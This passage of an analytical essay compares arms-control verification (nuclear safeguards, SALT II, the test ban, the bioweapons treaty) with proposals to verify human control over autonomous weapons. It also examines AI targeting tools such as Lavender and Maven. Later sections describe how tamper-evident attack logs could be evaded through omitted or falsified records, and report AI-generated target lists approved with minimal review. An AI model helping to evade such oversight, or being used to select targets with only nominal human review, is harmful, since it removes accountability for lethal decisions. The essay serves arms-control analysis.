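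Experts dispute the numbers. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, a serious problem for an agency short of money. He accepts that the present figure may leave a gap in the system. Large plants are another weak point, because one that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent could lose 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, within the margin of error. But inspectors can work with a somewhat wrong number as long as it is the same for everyone, and the present values date back to at least 1980.

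This method supports only narrow conclusions. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's finding that the material and facilities under its safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan "remained in peaceful activities". India and Pakistan have both tested nuclear weapons, but the finding can still be true because it covers only the items these states placed under inspection. Iraq was able to run a secret enrichment programme before 1991 because inspectors checked only the material it had declared. In 1992, however, IAEA inspectors needed no definition of a weapon to discover from samples that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted.

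The NPT also forbids nuclear powers to transfer "control over such weapons". This is the closest the treaty comes to the term "human control", but inspectors cannot measure it by a quantity of material and have no other way to check it. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries whose own aircraft would carry some of them in a war. It says it controls the bombs until then, while critics consider the arrangement a breach of the treaty. The Nautilus Institute calls the legal problem intractable.

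### SALT II and the missiles nobody could open

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, had a different problem, because its negotiators knew exactly what they wanted to limit but couldn't see it. The treaty allowed each side 820 land-based launchers for missiles carrying several warheads that could each fly to a separate target. A satellite photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads are inside. In November 1975, the *SALT TWO Joint Draft Text* (1975) still listed verification of these missiles as unresolved.

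Under the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), if either side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, even if the type had also flown with a single warhead. A similar rule covered launchers. A flight test is much easier to observe than the inside of a silo, because the missile travels thousands of kilometres and releases its warheads high above the ground, where the other side's radars can follow them.

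Under the type rule, a Soviet RS-18 with one warhead counted as a missile with several. The rule was designed to overcount multiple-warhead missiles rather than risk missing some. It also leaves the owner to resolve any ambiguity, because a state that wants its single-warhead missiles left out of the count has to keep them visibly different. That state also has a reason not to test them with more warheads.

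The treaty counted every launcher in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as a launcher for multiple-warhead missiles, probably because the silos there looked too similar to tell apart. If either side later converted its launchers, the ones for multiple-warhead missiles had to be recognizable by their external features.

The treaty handled aircraft slightly differently because the same airframe can serve as a bomber or a tanker. It listed the existing heavy bombers by name, including the American B-52 and the Soviet Tupolev-95, and left future types to be decided case by case. An aircraft of a listed type was exempt from the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. A missing bomb bay would probably qualify. The Soviet Union had six months from the treaty's entry into force to give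 31 Myasishchev tankers such features.

Under the treaty, a simple external mark was enough to distinguish B-52s with long-range cruise missiles from those without. American engineers later added a rounded fairing to the wing roots of some B-52s so that Soviet satellites could recognise the cruise-missile carriers. When neither a rule nor a mark would work, the negotiators wrote an exception. Tupolev-142s, submarine hunters closely related to the Tupolev-95, counted as a different type "in their current configuration".

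Each side did its own checking with satellites, radars and other "national technical means". The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* barred each side from interfering with the other's surveillance or deliberately concealing what that surveillance was meant to observe, and referred ambiguous cases to a standing commission of the two governments. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments said they would respect its limits. The approach continued in the 1991 treaty on reducing these arms, which, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, counted each new type of missile at the highest number of warheads with which it had flown.

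SALT II does define some terms precisely, however. Its definition of throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, depends partly on whether a device can add more than 1,000 metres per second to a warhead's speed. The negotiators avoided a definition that depended on something they couldn't see. Counting things to avoid arguments about words is likely to lead to many small arguments instead, though these are easier to settle.

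### A test ban that does not define an explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it "does not define what an explosion is", the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis says in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). Nuclear powers still set off conventional explosives around small amounts of plutonium to check that their weapons work. The treaty permits these experiments if they are "subcritical", meaning that they do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The lack of a definition causes difficulty with slightly larger experiments that do start one but release very little energy.

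Daryl Kimball says in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that all five nuclear powers in the NPT understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Experts call this the zero-yield standard. Lewis thinks that China and Russia may believe the ban allows chain reactions if the explosion is small enough. Both accounts could be true, because a government can endorse one reading in public and act on another.

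The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors the ban with a network that will have 337 facilities when complete, 307 of which were operating in February 2026. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound under water, infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive traces. The first three types can locate an event, and radioactive traces, if any escape, can show that it was nuclear.

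Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, described the limits of its monitoring network to Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The network was designed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT and can now detect 500 tonnes, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd expects further improvement but said the network will never be able to register explosions with yields close to zero. The CTBTO (2025) was therefore too broad in claiming in October 2025 that the network would detect any nuclear test explosion anywhere.

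The treaty also provides for consultations, confidence-building measures and, as a last resort, on-site inspections to address the gap below 500 tonnes. Inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force, which requires all 44 states listed in an annex to ratify it. According to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, including only 35 of the 44 listed in the annex. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

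The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) argues that all signatories must respect the treaty's object and purpose even before it enters into force. In 2016 the five powers stated that a test explosion would defeat that object and purpose. But under the general law of treaties, this duty lapses once a signatory makes clear that it will not join. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, so the American obligation is at least debatable.

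### The allegation against China

On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of breaking the ban. In a speech reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno alleged that China had carried out a yield-producing test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He also alleged that China hid its tests by "decoupling", which usually means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American report six years earlier had raised concerns about Chinese activity without concluding that China had tested.

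The same day, the CTBTO (2026) stated that its network had not detected anything consistent with a nuclear test at that time. The network has a threshold of 500 tonnes, so it can't rule out a smaller explosion. China's ambassador in Vienna was therefore wrong to argue, in *Ambassador Li Song Firmly Refutes U.S. Accusation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), that the statement fully demonstrates that the charge is groundless.

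The United States then overstated its case too. On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, disclosed that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 from China's test site at Lop Nur, and claimed it was very unlikely to be anything but an explosion. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, said the ratio of the seismic waves fitted an explosion, but the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural event remained possible. In its second statement, the CTBTO (2026) described two very small events twelve seconds apart and said it could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

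The dispute remains unresolved. China and Russia both deny US accusations of nuclear testing, Lederer (2026) reported in August in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. On 30 September, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). In October, Kimball said that nobody had independently confirmed the US accusations.

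The missing definition plays a small part in the dispute with China. Everyone would count a blast of hundreds of tons as an explosion, and DiNanno argued that China concealed its tests because it knew that they broke its commitments. The two governments disagree about what happened. The definition is more relevant to the older American charge that Russia has conducted supercritical tests, which start a growing chain reaction but may release very little energy. A zero-yield clause in the treaty would have deprived Russia of an excuse, but it would not have helped seismologists detect such tests. A ban on explosions above 500 tonnes would have suited their instruments, but it would have allowed all smaller explosions.

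With no inspection available, each government acts on its own reading of the evidence. Yeaw argued that a country that keeps to zero yield while its rivals test is at "an intolerable disadvantage", The Washington Times (2026) reported. AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States is ready to conduct its own low-yield tests. Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026) reports that a Russian envoy warned in November that Russia would respond in proportion if others tested. The Arms Control Association would rather have the nuclear powers agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites. Campaigners first proposed this in 2005, when some states dismissed it as premature.

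### A ban by purpose that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, has no inspectors and no verification system. A state that suspects a breach can do little more than consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council. The convention bans germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same culture can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. This wording covers future inventions as well as known diseases.

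The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then built an enormous secret weapons programme, much of it behind a civilian front. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not acknowledge the programme's existence until 1992.

The Soviet programme does not prove that vague treaties fail, because it was illegal on any reading of the Biological Weapons Convention and a tighter definition would not have stopped it. The convention lacked a quantity that inspectors could measure. A fermenter for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a tiny sample can become a large stock within weeks, so there is no biological equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. Negotiators worked on a system of declarations and visits until 2001, when the United States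 rejected the draft, arguing that the system would not catch cheaters but would expose commercial and defence secrets.

The remaining check is mostly one government's opinion of another. The US State Department publishes a yearly report on compliance. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) found that the report's biological section covered only Russia in 2018 but several more countries a year later. More states may have started suspicious work, or the State Department may only have decided to write about more of them.

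A purpose-based ban can still work, though. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also prohibits chemicals according to their purpose, so states cannot evade it by inventing new ones. It adds lists of particular chemicals that states must declare, which give inspectors something specific to check.

### What human control offers an inspector

Nuclear safeguards work because a state can't make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, even if it can hide a workshop fairly easily. Weapons without human control have no comparable physical bottleneck, since a software update may be enough to remove the need for approval. Advanced chips may be a bottleneck for the largest AI models, but a munition that recognises one kind of radar can run on much less advanced chips.

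Checking for a visible trait, as SALT II did for aircraft, is more promising. Nobody can recall a munition that has no radio receiver, and an inspector can confirm that the receiver is absent by opening the casing. Finding a receiver proves much less about human control. Protected records of each attack might eventually provide better evidence, but they would have to come from the force under suspicion.

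SALT II's type rule would work poorly for autonomous weapons. Suppose the parties agreed to count every munition as autonomous if its model had ever attacked a target without an operator's approval. Flight tests would not reveal which models these were, because a munition follows the same path whether or not an operator approved the attack. The parties could avoid this problem by counting every model that new software could make autonomous, but that would probably cover most modern guided weapons, including many that nobody wants to restrict. Overcounting was tolerable in SALT II because missiles with multiple warheads were a distinct and fairly small class.

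States must also want the counting to work. The Soviet Union and the United States each wanted a ceiling on the other's missiles, and their arsenals were similar enough that the same ceiling suited both. The test ban shows that such an interest can survive bad relations. Russia hosts 32 of the network's facilities and finished the last one in December 2023, shortly after withdrawing its ratification. Floyd told Chernenko that Russian experts were taking part in a large inspection exercise in Namibia.

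The benefit to rival armed forces of measuring human control over each other's weapons is less clear. A force that reveals how long its operators take to approve an attack also tells its enemy how fast it can react. Russia, which opposes new limits on autonomous weapons, has little reason to help anyone count such weapons. Rivals may find it easier to agree on armed drones that patrol near a border, since neither side wants a lost radio link to start a war.

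### How far the comparison holds

The best argument against the comparison is that the NPT could leave "nuclear weapon" undefined because hardly anyone disagreed about what one was, whereas states leave human control undefined because they do disagree about it. On this view, the older treaties relied on a shared but unwritten meaning, so they can't show that verification works without one. The NPT's history with the word "control" supports this argument, as does the trouble over tiny chain reactions.

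In the SALT II negotiations, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how to classify the Soviet Backfire bomber. American officials suspected that it could reach the United States, which would have made it a heavy bomber, while the Soviet Union insisted that it was a medium-range aircraft. Neither side gave way. Brezhnev instead promised not to build more than thirty a year, a limit the United States could monitor without any agreement on the bomber's classification.

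A more serious objection is that plutonium and flight tests are necessary steps towards the weapons the treaties limit. A state without fissile material cannot build a nuclear bomb, whatever its intentions. A recall function is not necessary for human judgement in the same way, since an attentive officer may launch a munition that nobody can recall.

Much of what the inspectors and satellites observed was observable because negotiators made it so, which supports the comparison. A treaty required the Soviet tankers to look different, the B-52s got their fairings so that foreign satellites could identify them, and 8 kilograms became the threshold because the IAEA needed one. Makers of autonomous weapons could likewise build in a physical switch that keeps the warhead safe until a signal arrives from a separate console, and inspectors could check the wiring without reading any source code. The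 inspectors still wouldn't know whether a person or another program had sent the signal.

A SALT II clause on cruise missiles may be the most useful precedent. Under it, a missile's range is the distance it can fly until it runs out of fuel, regardless of its programmed route. States could measure the range of loitering munitions the same way, because inspectors can measure a fuel tank or a battery, and a software update can't make it larger. Such a limit would restrict how far and how long a munition could fly if something went wrong, and states could agree to it for that reason alone.

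## Tamper-evident records of each attack

A limit on a munition's range does not show whether a person decided on a particular attack. The most developed proposal for checking this comes from the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who want armed forces to keep a tamper-evident record of every attack, one in which others can detect any later change. They set out the idea in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who campaign for limits on military robots. Altmann updated it in *Verification Is Possible* (2024).

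They assume nobody can prove that a weapon's software lacks an autonomous mode. Armed forces are unlikely to let foreigners read the control program, and even if they did, a later update could add such a mode after the inspection. A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, since bomb bays and mounting points under the wings are visible. But Altmann counts around 40 countries that already own armed drones and will not give them up soon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI systems in general lack an equivalent of the physical measurements that arms control has relied on.

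Gubrud and Altmann would therefore have inspectors check after an attack whether a human had controlled it. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) accepted that a ban on autonomous weapons as such may be impractical to verify, but thought that a requirement for human control in each use of force could be. Under the treaty he and Altmann have in mind, a human would have to select every target and order every engagement. Watching a machine and stepping in when it went wrong would not be enough. The main exceptions would be defences against incoming shells and missiles, which would still need an accountable commander.

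### From the console to the archive

Suppose an operator flies an armed drone by remote control and fires a missile at a truck. Under the proposal, the console stores the video and other data that the operator saw, a second video showing the operator's hands and view of the console, and the commands it received. It also stores codes for the operator and the responsible commander. These codes could be stored on physical keys that the two people must guard at all times, and the weapon would not work without them. The record runs from just before the target is selected until shortly after the order to fire, and the state keeps it.

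A device on the console then computes a short code, called a hash, from the record and stores it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because anyone may study its hardware and software. They call the hash and time together a "use of force identifier", which the console sends over the radio link to a second glass box on the drone. The second box also records the missile's launch time and stores a hash of the drone's own data.

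Comparing the two clocks shows whether the order came before the launch. If the console logged the order at 14:02:10, the order may have caused a launch at 14:02:12, but a launch at 14:02:08 had another cause. The identifier's presence on the drone also shows that the drone and the console were in contact.

An international treaty body would register every remotely operated weapon, inspect the boxes periodically and download their contents. Altmann later added that each state could gather the identifiers on a national server, from which the treaty body could collect them more often.

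### How a hash fixes a record

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the King James Book of Genesis as an example. A common hash function called SHA-256 turns the book's 39,808 words into 64 characters that begin "675d7731". Anyone who enters exactly the same text gets the same 64 characters, but a single missing comma produces a completely different string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the text, and there is no known practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

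Suppose a state deposits the hash of an attack record with the treaty body in March. The hash reveals nothing about the video in the record. When the treaty body asks for the record in December, the state hands it over and inspectors run it through the same hash function. If the result matches the March hash, nobody has changed the record since then. If the state discovered in April that the truck it hit was full of refugees, it could not replace the video without the inspectors detecting the change.

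A hash hides a record only if outsiders can't guess the record's contents. Nobody could guess a video, but a short record might contain only a date, a unit and one of fifty target types, and an enemy could hash every combination until one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the record before hashing it.

Gubrud and Altmann also want states to be able to reveal selected details of an attack. A single hash over the whole record doesn't allow that, because inspectors need the complete record to recompute the hash. The force would have to hash each field separately, together with its own random number. It could then show inspectors the time of the order without revealing the video.

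The hash must also reach someone the state does not control. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the logs that civilian AI agents write, counts a log as tamper-evident only if it has a second writer or a reference point outside the system. A chain of entries signed only by the software that wrote them does not qualify. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several places where a hash could be deposited, including time-stamping services, public logs that allow additions but no deletions, and ledgers run by a closed group of members. Rival states would probably prefer a treaty body, or an intermediary that both trust.

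A deposit proves that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not that it is true. Before the deposit, the record's integrity depends entirely on the glass box. If inspectors read the box twice a year, the owner has sole custody of some hashes for nearly six months, which is a good reason to prefer remote collection.

### Who can ask for a record

In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann proposed letting the treaty body request a record only when it had enough evidence of an illegal autonomous attack. A year later they added that states might also accept a quota of random checks, and Altmann's 2024 article allows either. Grounds for suspicion could include a reaction too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly steer.

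*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) argues that outsiders could look for such signs with their own sensors and examine crashed drones, even if the owner refuses to cooperate. This evidence is usually ambiguous, since large numbers of drones can also fly pre-programmed routes without an operator for each. It may still justify a request for the record.

Altmann expects the treaty body to wait some months, though probably not much longer than a year, before it asks for the original data, so that the contents no longer affect the fighting. The state would then hand over the data, and the treaty body would check the hash and judge the attack. He leaves open whether governments would ever show these recordings to the public.

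### Checking the software instead

*Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), by the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), is a four-page briefing for policymakers on the difficulties of verification and possible solutions. It does not aim to present its own regime. In a statement to states the same year, iPRAW argued that human control should be the central concept rather than definitions of autonomy or automation, much as Gubrud had five years earlier.

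Mittelsteadt disputes the premise that inspectors would have to read all of a weapon's software, and his report offers an alternative. Most of a drone's subsystems, such as fuel management, have nothing to do with who orders an attack. States could keep those closed, and inspectors would assume that AI runs them. Inspectors would examine only the subsystem that releases weapons and trace where its commands come from. A small program at the border of that subsystem, which Mittelsteadt calls a checkpoint, could accept coordinates from a navigation AI but reject an order to fire unless it came from a human source.

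Inspectors would then hash the approved code and check on later visits that the hash still matches. A device on the drone could also recompute the hash regularly and broadcast it. Mittelsteadt also considers looking for specialised AI chips, though small drones may not need them, and monitoring a processor's electromagnetic emissions, which change when it runs unfamiliar code.

Mittelsteadt's approach could reveal a forbidden change before an attack, which Gubrud and Altmann's cannot. But every correction to the code changes its hash, so inspectors cannot distinguish a harmless repair from a hidden autonomous mode until they return. Mittelsteadt admits that many existing weapons would need redesigning because their subsystems are too interconnected. A checkpoint may also not show whether a person or another program sent an order from the console, and the keys and the video of the operator's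 hands are better evidence of that. The methods would probably work best together, with each attack record including the hash of the weapon-release software.

### How many records to open

Suppose a share *f* of a force's attacks lacks the required authorisation and inspectors open *n* records at random. Each record has a probability of 1 − *f* of being in order, so the probability that all of them are in order is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The inspectors therefore find at least one unauthorised attack with probability

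*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

The table shows how many records they must open for a 95 per cent chance of success. The last column assumes that they recognise only four out of five unauthorised attacks when they see the record.

| Share of attacks without authorisation | Records needed if inspectors recognise every case | Records needed if they recognise 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 | 74 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 373 |
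| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 3,744 |

These numbers hardly depend on the total number of attacks, provided the total is much larger than the sample. In a small campaign, inspectors need fewer records. For example, if 4 out of 400 attacks lacked authorisation, 211 records would be enough.

If all 59 records in a random sample are in order, inspectors can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the recorded attacks lacked authorisation. In a war with 10,000 recorded attacks, almost 500 unauthorised attacks could still go undetected. Random checks are therefore suited to finding frequent violations. A single autonomous attack on an enemy headquarters would have a 0.6 per cent chance of appearing in the sample, so inspectors would need a specific suspicion to find it.

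### Attacks that nobody wrote down

The calculation fails if the force leaves attacks out of its records. If a force carries out 1,000 attacks, 50 of them without authorisation, and records them all, a sample of 59 records has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 50. If it records only 10 of the 50, the sample comes from 960 records and the chance falls to about 46 per cent. If it records none of them, no sample will include an unauthorised attack. Hashing does not help, because the omitted attacks have no records to hash.

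Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains the same problem with an example from civilian software, an AI agent that sends emails for a firm. A hash can show that nobody altered the agent's log, but no field in the log reveals an email that the agent never logged. Zhao's remedy is to compare the log in both directions with an independent record that every relevant action must reach. For emails, this is the firm's mail gateway. For munitions, the closest equivalent is the depot:

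*opening stock + deliveries − closing stock − documented tests and losses = munitions used in attacks*

Say a brigade starts the year with 1,200 loitering munitions, receives 300 and has 640 left, so 860 are gone. Its files document 90 test firings and 40 munitions that burned in a depot fire, which leaves 730. If the treaty body holds identifiers for only 700 attacks with one munition each, the brigade has to explain 30 munitions. (The figures are invented.)

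This resembles plutonium accounting, except that each munition can carry a serial number, so inspectors can ask about thirty particular objects. They can also check the attack records against the stock, because a record for a munition that is still on the shelf must be wrong. The ban on chemical weapons sets a precedent. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the body that oversees the ban reconciles states' annual declarations with audits of trade and facility records.

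The thirty munitions may have crashed, a clerk may have miscounted, or the brigade may have used them in unrecorded attacks. A force hiding such attacks would probably report the munitions as losses, so inspectors would also have to check a sample of reported losses. They would also need to monitor factories and imports, because comparing stock with the records would not reveal the use of munitions that were never recorded.

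Stocktaking should work best for expensive weapons that a force owns in small numbers. Kallenborn notes that Russia and Ukraine have both built and fielded more than a million drones. If 1 per cent of a million drones disappeared without explanation, there could be 10,000 unrecorded attacks. Reusable drones are even harder to account for, because one aircraft may drop hundreds of ordinary bombs, so inspectors would have to count the bombs too.

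The people under attack can provide another independent record. A government whose fuel depot explodes at 03:15 could ask the treaty body whether its enemy deposited an identifier for that minute. The identifier does not reveal the location, so if there were many attacks that night, the enemy might have to open the location field of several records. If no record matches, either the enemy left the attack out of its records or someone else was responsible.

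### What two rivals could agree to log

Gubrud and Altmann designed their records for a treaty whose parties share a definition of human control. Several governments would reject their standard, which requires a commander to be able to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and to hold fire if the system doesn't provide enough information to tell them apart.

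States that reject a shared definition of human control could still agree on much of what to record about each attack. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for civilian AI agents, lists what to record about a human decision: who made it, with what authority, on what information, when, and with what changes. States could record all of these without agreeing on how much control is enough.

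The table shows how the two rivals from the beginning might each interpret the record of one radar-hunting munition. One requires an officer to judge every attack, while the other requires only that an officer launch the weapon and be able to call it back.

| Field | Entry | "An officer judges every attack" | "An officer launches it and can recall it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People responsible | Two key codes | Necessary | Necessary |
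| Launch order | 14:02 | Not enough alone | The main human decision |
| Target settings | One model of radar, within a ten-kilometre box | Too general, since nobody chose a particular radar | Sufficient |
| Last confirmed radio contact | 14:31 | After this, nobody could approve a target | After this, nobody could recall the munition |
| Radar detected | 14:40 | An officer should have judged the attack now | No new decision needed |
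| Impact | 14:41 | Breach | Breach, unless the standard exempts jamming |

The rivals may accept every entry and still disagree about whether the order at 14:02 was enough. But the record raises a problem for the second state even under its own standard, because the munition struck ten minutes after the last confirmed contact. If that state published its standard without mentioning jamming, its rival can accuse it of breaching that standard before the two agree on what human control means.

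This depends on how precise the declared standard is. Zhao argues that outsiders can check a claim only if it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. Evidence can then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. "The operator can recall the munition until ten seconds before impact" could meet these conditions, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" could not because it has no rule for deciding whether the standard was met.

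States also need a definition to decide when to make a record. Gubrud and Altmann's console record starts shortly before an operator selects a target, but nobody selects a target for the radar munition after launch. A state might claim that there was no attack decision to record at 14:40. Rivals could avoid this argument by logging physical events, namely every launch and, where the link allows, every strike.

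Judging the record of an attack still requires a definition of human control. Gubrud and Altmann complained that the Pentagon's definition of target selection doesn't make clear whether an operator must move a cursor over a target or can just say "go". A good record would show which of these happened, but inspectors would still have to decide whether it was enough human control. The record also wouldn't show whether the operator had thought about the target, a problem that AI-proposed targets in Gaza and Iran have made urgent.

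### Objections from armed forces

Attack records are among armed forces' most closely guarded information. Gubrud and Altmann reply that the treaty body would hold only hashes until it asked for a record, and that someone who stole its whole database would learn nothing useful. This is too optimistic, because the database would also contain time stamps, which show when and how often each console ordered an attack. A force could hide this by combining a week's hashes into one, but that would make it harder for the treaty body to match an identifier with a reported strike. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes the general dilemma that every added measure of assurance may expose valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves uncertainty.

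Altmann's delay also protects plans better than equipment. A video from last year no longer reveals where a unit is, but it may show the quality of a camera that the force will use for another decade. Opening only individual fields of a record would help, but inspectors who see just a time and two key codes can't judge what the operator knew.

Lost weapons are a more practical difficulty. A loitering munition destroys its own glass box when it explodes, so Altmann would have it send its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station would compute both hashes. In 2024 he still listed rules for such weapons as unfinished work. If the enemy also destroys the control station, only the identifiers already sent elsewhere survive. A treaty would have to specify how many undecidable attacks to tolerate. Gaps in the records that cluster around one disputed night would be more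 suspicious than the same number spread over a year.

Jamming is probably the hardest case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that autonomous military systems may operate where communications are denied and act faster than a commander can intervene. Under Gubrud and Altmann's treaty, a remotely operated weapon that has lost its link may not attack, so a missing identifier on the weapon suggests a breach. States that permit such attacks would need another rule. They could deposit the launch settings before the weapon leaves and have it keep its own log for inspectors to read if it returns. If it exploded out of contact, only the launch record would remain. Armed forces want autonomy partly because of jamming, so the records are likely to be least complete for the attacks that most concern inspectors.

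A hash also does not prevent a force from recording something false. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and claim only that an evidence trail can be hard to forge. The best protection is to have several people and devices produce records separately, then to compare those records with each other, with the stocks and with reports from the other side. A force might get one false record past this comparison, but it would find it much harder to produce thousands of consistent ones. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically.

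Mittelsteadt assumes that a sufficiently determined state can deceive any inspector. He cites Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary, who held that verification should detect militarily significant violations early enough to stop the violator from benefiting. In a short war, a check made months after the attack is too late for that. It may still deter a commander who doesn't know which records inspectors will open, and Mittelsteadt considers deterrence a legitimate second purpose of verification.

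A government at war may also refuse to hand over anything. The deposited hash would make the refusal obvious, since the treaty body could name the minute of the attack and the state could hardly claim to have kept no record. A treaty could make refusal itself a breach, so nobody would have to infer guilt from silence. But a government that feared defeat would probably accept the penalty and might also expel the inspectors.

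Altmann considers political will the main obstacle, because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks and the extra devices would cost little compared with the weapons. The cost argument is more convincing for large drones than for very cheap ones. He suggests that states could begin before any treaty exists, with a voluntary scheme in which a trusted intermediary holds the hashes and confirms on request that a recording is authentic. Border patrols would again be a good place to start, because the records can also help the side that keeps them. If a fault made a patrol drone fire across the border, its owner would have good reason to want proof that nobody had ordered the shot.

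## AI-proposed targets in Gaza and Iran

The Israeli and American armed forces both use decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a human to approve. Both maintain that people make the final decisions. Critics of Israel's campaign in Gaza and the American one in Iran mostly accept that somebody approved the strikes, but doubt that the approval amounted to control. An attack record of the kind Gubrud and Altmann propose would show who approved an attack and when, so it would settle little about either campaign.

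### Lavender and Gospel

The main allegations about Israel's systems come from two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Common Dreams reports that Yuval Abraham, a reporter for both outlets, spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and personally used AI to generate targets. The Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings to bomb, and the Lavender system proposes people.

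According to the officers' account in Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list had as many as 37,000 names. Longreads (2024) quotes the original article as saying that early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer said that humans often acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target, enough to confirm that the person was male. The army reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

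If that error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. An officer who checked only the target's sex would miss every man Lavender had wrongly marked.

The officers spoke anonymously, and Fortune could not verify their claims. Six first-hand accounts are hard to dismiss, but the 20-second figure seems to come from one officer, and only a log of approvals could show how typical it was.

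The Israeli military replied that the software's output is only advisory and that humans make the key targeting decisions, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* notes that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, Sumability's summary of CNN's reporting, says the military denied using AI to identify terrorists. That denial directly contradicts the officers, but the claim that the output is advisory does not, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the final decision.

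Less is known about Gospel. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory" that generates targets almost automatically, according to The Conversation. Sari (2026), also relying on press reports, writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Gospel compares phone, image and location data before it raises an alert, for instance to confirm that a suspicious phone number is at a particular address. This is a real check, but the software performs it on its own proposal.

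### Maven in the Iran war

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data. It drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around a possible target. A user can select the target, compare the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, helps users search and interpret the data.

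Reports often confuse the number of targets that American forces struck with the number that Maven proposed. The first number is fairly well documented:

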